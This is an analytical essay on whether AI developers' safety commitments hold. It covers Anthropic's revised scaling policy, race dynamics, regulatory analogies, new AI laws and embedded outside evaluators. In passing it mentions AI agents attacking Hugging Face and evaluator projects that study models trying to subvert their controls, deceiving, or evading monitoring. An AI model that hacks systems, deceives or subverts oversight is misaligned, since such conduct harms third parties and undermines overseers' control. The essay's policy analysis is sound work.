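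The old promise already had an exception. In 2023 Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover any rival that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. If Anthropic used this exception, it would have had to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act.

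The revision therefore changed the default more than the principle. It is as if the heater company had once promised to run the 500-hour test unless a rival sold untested heaters, and now promised to run it only if its rivals also ran it or if it was far ahead of them.

### When a lone pause would help

The first premise is most persuasive when a rival has already released a dangerous model. A second, similar model then adds little danger, so holding it back protects few people. The old exception was written for this case. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the new policy goes further, because it would let Anthropic be the first to cross a threshold without the safeguards it once required. Its model might then add a great deal of danger.

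The policy's appendix on competitors partly addresses this by directing Anthropic to delay a highly capable model while it has a significant lead. But a company one month ahead may not consider its lead significant, even though it is still the first to create the danger. Such narrow leads are common. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Dario Amodei thinks American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

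Whether a pause by one company raises the risk of disaster depends on how much less careful its rivals are and whether the pause would persuade any of them to slow down. Suppose the chance of disaster is 10% if the careful company leads and 20% if a rival does. A pause gives a rival the lead, but with probability q it also persuades the rivals to slow down, which cuts the chance of disaster to 5%. The chance of disaster after a pause is then 5q + 20(1 − q) per cent, so pausing is safer than staying in the lead only if q is above two thirds.

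If the rival is nearly as careful, so that the chance of disaster under its lead is 12%, pausing is safer once q is above about 29%. These numbers are invented, but the choice depends heavily on how careful the company thinks it is. A company that overestimates its own caution will also overestimate the danger of letting a rival lead.

Critics of Karnofsky also questioned whether a company can stay "careful" while matching the speed of a careless one. Caution partly means going slowly, so a developer that moves as fast as its rival has given up some of it. The developer might still build better safeguards than its rival, in which case the premise would be weaker but still partly hold.

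Karnofsky's estimate of q is low. He expected that, in the politics of early 2026, a lone pause would make Anthropic look deluded and help its rivals raise money and recruit staff. He added that the leader of a race is the most credible party to propose a draw. GovAI's researchers thought a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have prompted others to act, although they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

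### The signal to other companies

Abandoning a promise may also influence other developers. Many modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and GovAI worries that they will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own without adding anything in return. thezvi similarly complains that a company that endorses the logic of a race makes others less willing to accept the disadvantages of restraint.

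The evidence so far is inconclusive. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had added their terms about rivals before Anthropic made its change. Two months after that change, Meta and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks, and both strengthened more commitments than they weakened.

Karnofsky rejects the comparison with the first player to defect in a prisoner's dilemma. He says some companies close behind the leaders would see any pause as an opportunity. But rivals in a single-round prisoner's dilemma behave the same way, so his observation supports the comparison. It also implies that someone outside the game has to change the payoffs.

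Karnofsky accepts much of this. He wrote that society cannot leave the problem to the companies, and that regulators might as well learn that no company plans to pause alone. GovAI replied that, by this logic, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for strong regulation in early 2026 than it was.

### Whether safety work needs a place at the front

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that if the company stopped while others went ahead, it would probably "lose relevance as an innovator who understands the frontier". His argument has some merit because researchers need access to the most capable models to study them, and most of those models belong to the companies that build them.

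But almost any developer could use this argument to justify almost any risk. The journalist Garrison Lovely, whom thezvi quotes, observed that a company that believes the race is better with it taking part can never decide to stop racing. Other critics pointed out that the people making this judgement stand to become very rich if the company keeps growing. The premise may still be true, but these objections are a reason to want evidence from someone with less at stake.

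Amodei's own essays make the premise look weaker. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, he called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well. If he is right, a developer that paused would still have plenty to learn from its existing models for some time, though its findings might apply less and less to its rivals' newer ones.

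In his November essay, Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which good practices at one company spread because job candidates, and sometimes customers, ask for them elsewhere. He writes that this works best for the leading company but still works to some extent for others. A company that fell from first place to third would therefore lose only some of its influence, less than Kaplan's remark suggests.

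### Thresholds that a company prefers not to cross

Under the old policy, Anthropic's own staff decided whether a model had crossed a threshold, and if they decided it had, the company might have to stop. Karnofsky says this distorted its risk assessments. The company thought it had a reasonable chance of reaching its higher thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect model weights from state-backed thieves by then without a pause that might last years, or something nearly as burdensome.

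The evidence was also too unclear to draw a sharp line between low and high risk. Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large controlled trial, Karnofsky said the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high.

His account also contains evidence for strict requirements. He credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons, which required many departments with other priorities to cooperate. He concludes that a requirement works when it is ambitious but achievable. That standard favours promises a company can meet with effort, but those may not be enough to make its models safe.

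OpenAI declared that Astra had crossed its "Critical" threshold, which showed that a company can resist the temptation to avoid such a declaration. But OpenAI's framework did not require it to stop altogether, so it had less reason to avoid the declaration than Anthropic would have had.

Anthropic could have kept the threshold and let outsiders decide when a model had crossed it. The company argues that no well-established organisations exist to review its reports more broadly. GovAI replies that a commitment to work with such reviewers would encourage them to form. For now, Anthropic must get an outside review only if a model is extremely capable and the company has heavily redacted its report.

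Removing the automatic pause may well make reports more honest, since their authors have less to fear from a bad conclusion, but it also makes a bad conclusion less consequential. GovAI expects that a company would provoke less reaction by admitting to unacceptable risk while still justifying deployment than by breaking a promise to pause. Chris Painter of METR worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. This resembles the drift Vaughan described at NASA.

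### Who relied on the promise

Anthropic had always said that it might revise its policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that its employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company as Ulysses was bound to the mast. Most of these conversations were private, so outsiders cannot check them, but one public exchange supports his account. When a critic complained that the first policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger answered that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read it. He later said he had only been describing the conditions, not promising that they would never change.

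Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argued that Anthropic and its staff had used the promise to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and make the case for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to strict regulation. Karnofsky said he had seen few specific examples of people who had made important decisions because of the promise.

Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new policy, agreed that the promise had played some part in recruitment, and said that many employees, himself included, had presented the commitments as more ironclad than they were. He disagreed about regulation, because the company had hoped its promises would make similar legal requirements more likely.

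Thomas also said that many staff could read discussions of something like the new policy as early as January 2025. Yet Anthropic still presented the promise as firm in the version it published that May. Those discussions were not a decision, and the board approved the change only shortly before its release. Still, many insiders knew for a year that the promise was in doubt, while outsiders relying on it did not.

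A promise that its maker can change gives assurance only if something deters the maker from changing it. Karnofsky says the rewrite took a year of hard work, so Anthropic could not revise the policy whenever it liked. He would prefer future revisions to be somewhat easier, and wants people to judge them on their merits instead of assuming that a looser commitment is worse. thezvi answers that public anger at a broken promise was the only thing enforcing it.

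Ó hÉigeartaigh's deeper objection is that people need commitments most when circumstances are unfavourable. A promise to pause only when rivals make pausing easy would seldom change what a company does. Karnofsky replies that a rigid promise made in ignorance can force a company into an action that helps nobody. Both points are sound, but they conflict, because the later judgement that Karnofsky wants companies to be free to make is the one most exposed to commercial pressure.

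Habryka thought that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should still face consequences for having made the promise. GovAI similarly preferred that Anthropic drop the promise openly rather than keep it and fall behind, or keep it and invoke the exception, which would have tempted the company to understate how much risk it was adding.

Anthropic also had options between keeping the commitment and dropping it. GovAI itself suggests that the company could have promised a minimum level of staff or spending for its safety goals, or required its board to approve the release of any model above a certain level of ability. Neither measure would have stopped the company from competing, so competition gives little reason to leave them out.

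### Restraint without a promise

The argument for dropping the pause implies that a company under competitive pressure will rarely slow down alone. But within months, Anthropic and OpenAI had each slowed down on its own to some extent.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what it called a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). It did not quantify the cost. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns.

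That month Amodei had called for the industry to slow down. He said a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for anyone to learn much from the extra time. He said he had changed his mind because AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside each company, followed by coordination among developers in democracies and then between governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators.

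Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan.

When Amodei announced Anthropic's six-week training delay on 30 November, he said the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models and moved technical staff to safety and security work, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports. The company would have to wait 14 days before using newly trained models in research on their successors.

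The delay matters if rivals are only a few months behind. METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, a six-week delay gives up about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have in 2025. But the company can use the time to improve its other work, so the final model may be less than six weeks late.

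In April, thezvi promised to admit a mistake if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost. The six-week pause may or may not meet that condition. In the same post, thezvi also predicted something close to what happened, placing more hope in a developer taking a stand at the time than in one promising to take a stand later.

These decisions protected people in ways that a promise might not have, since a company can respond to a danger that nobody foresaw when the policy was written. But the company also decides when it has done enough. Anthropic said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. A binding commitment would have set the required level of security in advance and named someone else to check it.

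Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe AI could not be built safely. In a post on the same day as his November essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI called this a commitment every leading developer should be willing to make. Neither company specified in these statements what evidence would make it stop, so outsiders could not tell whether it had kept its word.

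### Whether the calls for rules serve the companies

Some critics see the companies' interest in regulation as another way to compete. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argued that rules for developers who can afford large legal teams would let the established companies write those rules and shut others out. He also said Amodei had not addressed how to control the officials who would enforce them. China's *Global Times* dismissed the September essay as an attempt to protect American dominance.

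Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that reactions to the September essay ranged from suspicion that it was a marketing ploy before Anthropic's stock market listing to complaints that its proposal was nowhere near strong enough. The company listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the largest such sale on record. It announced the delay eleven days later, and its shares rose 15.9% that day.

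The rise makes it harder to claim that investors always punish caution, but it does not show that investors reward caution, because one day's price reflects many things and the company's value had already fallen from about $2 trillion on its first day of trading to around $1.3 trillion.

Self-interest could explain a call for rules that bind everyone, but it explains the delay less well, since the delay set back only Anthropic. The company may have expected its reputation to benefit. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, notes that the company was facing mounting criticism from an AI safety community it had once counted as its closest ally. Whatever the motive, a rule that burdens newcomers can still prevent a catastrophe, so Le Pogam's warning is more relevant to how the rules are written than to whether there should be any.

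### Competition as a cause

Anthropic's own statements are unusually direct evidence that competition contributed to the February change. Kaplan said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Flaws in the policy's design also contributed. Karnofsky said that he was mainly correcting these, and some of them, such as the difficulty of setting thresholds years in advance, would exist even for a developer with no rivals.

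The autumn pauses show that restraint was possible despite competition, but they are not evidence that competition had weakened. Yeni Safak's *Anthropic researcher quits over AI safety fears* reports that Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September and accused both companies of racing towards self-improving AI. He called for formal agreements between rivals on the pace of development, or a temporary industry-wide ban on some advances. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four of its Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

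The attack on Hugging Face made the danger easier to see, which could have persuaded both companies to slow down even under the same pressure from rivals. OpenAI's pause may also have left Anthropic with less to lose by delaying, as one would expect in an assurance game. The two explanations are hard to separate because the events came close together. A better test would be whether either company holds back again when its nearest rival does not and no recent accident has alarmed the public.

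OpenAI says it is making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. The embedded evaluators could provide some of that information, but thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that developers have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. If that is right, the withheld access is clearer evidence of competitive pressure than either pause, because developers protect intellectual property largely to keep it from rivals.

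## What makes a safety commitment hold

In March the heater company promises a chain of shops that the laboratory will test every new model for 500 hours, and the chain orders 50,000 heaters. By September the chain has paid, and the test is holding up the launch. The promise has already won the order, so keeping it now only costs money. The risk of fire hasn't changed since March, and the directors may have been sincere when they made the promise.

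Economists call this time inconsistency. The best plan to announce may no longer be the best to follow once other people have acted on it. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave patents as an example in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). A government promises patents so that people will invent things, but once an invention exists, the public would gain if everyone could copy it. If inventors expect the government to break its promise, they have less reason to invent, so the government does better if it can make the promise binding.

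A promise to pause in a safety framework can help an AI developer recruit staff and reassure governments straight away. The disadvantage of pausing comes later, when a model is near a threshold and rivals are close behind.

### What a breach has to cost

A company that cares only about money will keep its promise if

p × (F + T) > G

Here G is what the company gains by breaking the promise, p is the chance that somebody discovers the breach and can prove it, F is the penalty, and T is the business the company loses because people stop trusting it.

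Suppose the heater company would gain $1 million by skipping the test. The penalty is $2 million, and lost trust would cost another $3 million. Outsiders would notice one breach in five, but the company promised tests only "where appropriate", so they could prove only half of the breaches they noticed. That makes p 10% and the expected cost $0.5 million, so the company skips the test.

| Change to the arrangement | p | Penalty plus lost trust | Gain from skipping | Expected cost of skipping |
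|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | $5 million | $1 million | $0.5 million |
| Precise wording | 20% | $5 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Precise wording and public test certificates | 40% | $5 million | $1 million | $2 million |
| A fine of $12 million | 10% | $15 million | $1 million | $1.5 million |
| The same duty on the rival | 10% | $5 million | $0.4 million | $0.5 million |

Precise wording alone gives the company no more reason to keep a safety commitment than to break it. Public certificates give it a reason to keep the commitment because anyone can see which models weren't tested. Binding the rival to the commitment also works, even though it doesn't make violations easier to detect, because the company no longer has to skip the test to keep up.

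The formula leaves out an easier way to escape a commitment, which is to rewrite it. A company that does this avoids the penalty for breaking its promise and loses trust only if people notice the new wording. A commitment therefore also needs something that makes it harder or slower to revise, such as a notice period or a requirement for an outsider's consent. The outsider could approve a change when the promise has become pointless, which would partly address Karnofsky's worry about rigid promises.

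Political theorists have reached a similar list. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses an account in which accountability requires that outsiders can observe the conduct, that a competent body can demand reasons for it, and that the same body can impose consequences. The formula leaves out the demand for reasons, but that demand matters when a company may have had a good excuse.

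Who does the checking also affects p. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and three colleagues, reports an experiment that changed this for about half the factories studied. The researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Under the old system, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit even when the true level was well above it. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely pass a factory, and those factories then polluted less. Because the reforms were introduced together, the experiment can't show which of them mattered most.

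### Drugs sold before the confirming trial

The US Food and Drug Administration created its accelerated approval programme in 1992 in response to the AIDS crisis. The programme lets companies sell some drugs for serious illnesses on the evidence of a surrogate endpoint, such as a shrinking tumour. In return, the company must usually run a further trial to confirm that patients benefit.

A company has a much stronger incentive to make this promise than to keep it. Before approval, the promise helps get the drug to market. After approval, the trial costs money and may end the drug's existing sales. Delays can also happen through no fault of the company, because patients hesitate to join a trial that may give them a placebo when their doctor can prescribe the drug.

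In *Delays in Confirmatory Trials* (2022), the health department's inspector general counted 278 accelerated approvals. Of these, 104 had unfinished confirmatory trials, and about a third of those (35) had at least one trial past its original completion date.

In a 2024 paper in *JAMA*, Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff followed 46 uses of cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. After a median of 6.3 years, 29 had moved to regular approval, ten had been withdrawn and seven were still unresolved. Only 20 of the 46 had been shown in trials to help patients live longer or better.

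Some withdrawals are a sign that the programme works, because if every confirming trial succeeded, the agency would probably be making patients wait too long for good drugs. The more serious problem is how long a drug can stay on sale after its trial fails. Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, received accelerated approval in 2011. A trial of about 1,700 women found no benefit, and in October 2020 the agency's drug centre proposed withdrawing it. The manufacturer contested the proposal, and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023.

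In December 2022, Congress passed a law that changed several terms of the bargain. The agency can now require a company to have its confirming trial under way before approval. It must set the trial's conditions by the date of approval, and companies must report progress every six months. Failing to pursue the trial diligently is now an offence, and a quicker procedure for withdrawing approval replaces the old hearing.

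The agency has used both of the main new powers. In February 2024 it completed its first withdrawal under the quicker procedure, of the myeloma drug Pepaxto. The process took about seven months from proposal to decision, compared with 30 for Makena, though Pepaxto was an easier case because its maker had already stopped selling it in the United States. In March 2024 the agency declined to approve Regeneron's lymphoma drug odronextamab because the confirming trials had not enrolled enough patients.

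Requiring the trial before approval works because the company still wants the agency's approval. The agency then depends less on punishing the company later. An AI law could similarly require a developer to show that its safeguards work before release.

The confirming trial can become a formality. Liu and colleagues found that of 48 cancer drug uses that moved to regular approval, only 19 did so on evidence that patients lived longer. Another 21 relied on how long patients went without their disease getting worse, which is often another surrogate. A company might also enrol a few patients so that the trial counts as under way, then proceed slowly.

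### Nuclear operators as one another's inspectors

The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 damaged the whole American nuclear industry, including companies that had done nothing wrong. That December the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, or INPO, to set standards and inspect its members' plants. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a study of INPO by the political scientist Joseph Rees, takes its title from the industry's belief that one more serious accident anywhere could close everybody's plants.

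INPO sends a team to each plant roughly every two years. Many of its inspectors are on loan from other operators, so they know the work and can take good ideas back to their own companies. The team rates the plant, and INPO shows the ratings to the chief executives at a private meeting. According to Rees, executives hated to look bad in front of their peers. The industry's mutual insurer also required membership and used the ratings in setting premiums.

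Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows the strength and limits of peer pressure. INPO had criticised the plant for years, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not fix the problems. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a scathing assessment for the company's directors, and its two top executives soon left. Rees concluded that INPO's influence depended partly on the backing of a regulator that could close a plant.

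The industry's record improved a great deal. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to around one a year in the early 1990s. The average reactor produced less than 60% of its potential output in 1980 and about 90% in the 2000s. But the NRC tightened its own rules over the same period, and a reactor that runs without interruption earns more, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to INPO. INPO also failed to prevent the corrosion at Davis-Besse.

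After the Bhopal disaster of 1984, American chemical manufacturers set up a similar programme called Responsible Care, but at first it had no outside inspection and no real penalties. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that members improved their environmental performance more slowly than other companies. Dirtier companies were also more likely to join. The contrast fits Rees's view that peer pressure needs to be backed by consequences, although the two industries differ in many other ways.

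INPO keeps its reports and ratings from the public, which critics consider the main flaw in the system. The watchdog group Critical Mass sued to obtain reports that INPO had given to the NRC, and in 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold them. INPO's defenders say staff would admit fewer mistakes if the reports were public. They may be right, but the secrecy also means people living near a plant have to trust an industry body to be strict with its own members. And a private rating can still become a target, if managers prepare for INPO's visit and relax afterwards.

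AI developers would find INPO hard to copy. In the 1980s most nuclear operators were regional monopolies, so they lost little by sharing their methods with one another. AI companies compete directly, and they treat much of the information an inspector would want as trade secrets.

### Laws on safety frameworks

By late 2026, several governments had made parts of the companies' promises compulsory. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act applies from January 2027.

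| | Duty | Checker | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Senate Bill 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents, usually within 15 days | The attorney general, with no routine outside audit | Up to $1 million per violation |
| The EU's AI Act and code of practice | Assess and reduce severe risks; signatories give the Commission's AI Office their frameworks and reports on their models | The AI Office, which can demand documents and evaluate models | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
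| New York's RAISE Act | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents within 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Work with independent outside auditors or evaluators | Evaluators that the company chooses | None of its own |

The penalties differ greatly in size. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue would gain $500 million by releasing a model before the promised safeguards are ready. A single $1 million fine from California would not deter it, even if the state were certain to discover the breach. The maximum European fine would be $1.5 billion, enough to deter the developer if the chance of paying it were above one third. Since August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to order a company to restrict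 or withdraw a model, which would take away the gain.

California's law does more to raise p than you would expect from its fines, because it protects employees who report serious dangers and bars companies from making materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. But each company writes the framework it must follow, and vague promises are hard to enforce, so the law could push companies towards vague frameworks that are easy to obey.

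The European code limits this by specifying more of what a framework must contain. It also calls for independent outside evaluation of the riskiest models, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator. Those exceptions are reasonable, but they could become routine. Signatories must review their frameworks at least once a year, but the review can become a routine re-approval of last year's document. The duties in the AI Act bind developers whether or not they sign the code.

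New York's short deadline for reporting incidents should reveal problems sooner. But if officials judge developers by how few incidents they report, they will favour those that make the least effort to find incidents, much as BP's injury rate looked better when workers kept quiet about injuries.

Illinois has passed a law that requires audits, which goes beyond California's requirements. The experiment in Gujarat suggests looking at who chooses and pays the auditors there. If developers do, an auditor who wants to be hired again has reason to be lenient, and a clean report may mean only that the paperwork was in order.

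The White House accord is the weakest of these arrangements as written, since a company could satisfy it by hiring a friendly auditor for a narrow task. Public promises can still have legal consequences. In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accused the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he also called its safety promises deceptive and asked a judge to make it change its practices and give up any profits from risky practices.

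Those profits could be far larger than a fine of $1 million. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI developer has found. No court has yet ruled on the claims. If the state wins, companies may take their promises more seriously or promise less.

The case also shows how much enforcement depends on information. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the complaint accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public material and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

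### Listing every change

When the law requires a company to follow a framework, it binds the company only to the latest version. Zhu argues that the justification California requires and the changelog in the European code are both the wrong document. A company can give an honest reason for a revision, such as making its rules less prescriptive, without saying which rules it loosened.

Zhu proposes an enumeration duty, which would require developers to list each material change to a commitment and state whether it strengthens or weakens it. Readers could then check the list against the text. If the heater company cut its test, for instance, its entry would read "laboratory test reduced from 500 hours to 100 (weaker)".

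The evidence for this remedy is suggestive but thin. Among the eight revisions that came with an account, those whose accounts listed more separate items tended to leave less unidentified (a rank correlation of −0.58). The length of the account was more weakly correlated (−0.24). Eight cases are too few to measure either relationship precisely. The existing duty to give reasons has not visibly helped. Companies failed to fully identify 60% of material changes in revisions before California's law took effect in January 2026 and 67% in revisions after it, though Zhu warns that there are too few revisions to show the law's effect.

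Requiring companies to list each change to their safety commitments would add little work, because a company has to know what it changed in order to justify it. The list would also help auditors, because an auditor who reads only the current version accepts every earlier weakening as the starting point. The EU's AI Office could compare versions itself without a new rule, since signatories already send it each update within five business days.

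A developer could technically comply by publishing a redline, but a redline marks a corrected comma the same way as a deleted promise, without showing which changes weaken the policy. Developers might also split one strengthening change into ten entries and bury a weakening one among them. A regulator could guard against this by checking a random sample of entries and penalising omissions. Even a perfect list only shows people what has changed, so weakening a promise has consequences for the developer only if customers, staff or officials object.

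### Evaluators inside the companies

A list of changes shows what a company has promised, but someone still has to check whether the company does it. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to bring in outside evaluators with access like an employee's. Both companies had begun by the end of November, on different terms.

Anthropic started with METR. It gave six METR staff company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the agreement most similar to METR's, under which six people will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them.

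| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Most internal systems that risk assessment staff use | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No internal Slack messages; restricted contact with staff |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

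Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's evaluators, the company must be involved before any substantive conversation. This restriction could matter a great deal, because an employee with a serious complaint might well keep quiet. Apollo also cannot publish what staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can say when OpenAI has refused.

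Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that these terms fall short of the September pledge. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, called that pledge an overpromise that the company was quietly walking back. He may not be impartial, but the terms support his point. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

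The other three projects at OpenAI are also narrow. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and plans to test its monitoring. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, so its project is closer to consultancy than inspection.

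Even when outside assessors get deep access, the public can be left with little to check. METR published its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but said that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. This project began before the September pledge and was separate from it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify. He defended them in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Publishing the evidence outsiders need to judge the danger might therefore also add to it.

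METR's access revealed at least one useful detail. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the claim was less certain in the private version of the same document, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. If so, the public statement was accurate but misleading, and only someone who had seen both versions could have noticed.

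Evaluators also need to be independent of the company they examine. METR accepts no payment for its work, though developers give it access and free use of their models. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that nobody should combine the two roles. Even an unpaid evaluator may soften its findings if it depends on the developer to invite it back.

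The presence of evaluators could become a proxy for safety. A company can truthfully announce that outsiders work in its offices while giving them narrow questions and too little time. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that six people cannot audit a frontier developer and will spend most of their time keeping up. Six people can still do useful work if they choose what to examine and say plainly what they left out. METR and Apollo both have the right to describe such limits.

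An evaluator's findings also need consequences. Mowshowitz recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the November report alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed its threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. This was her own reading, and McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own view. Under the policy, Anthropic decides which reading counts. KTVU reports that Amodei has called for mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and for blocking models that pass certain thresholds without better safeguards. Such a law would give an outside body the power to act on a finding like Cotra's, and it would bind Anthropic's rivals too.
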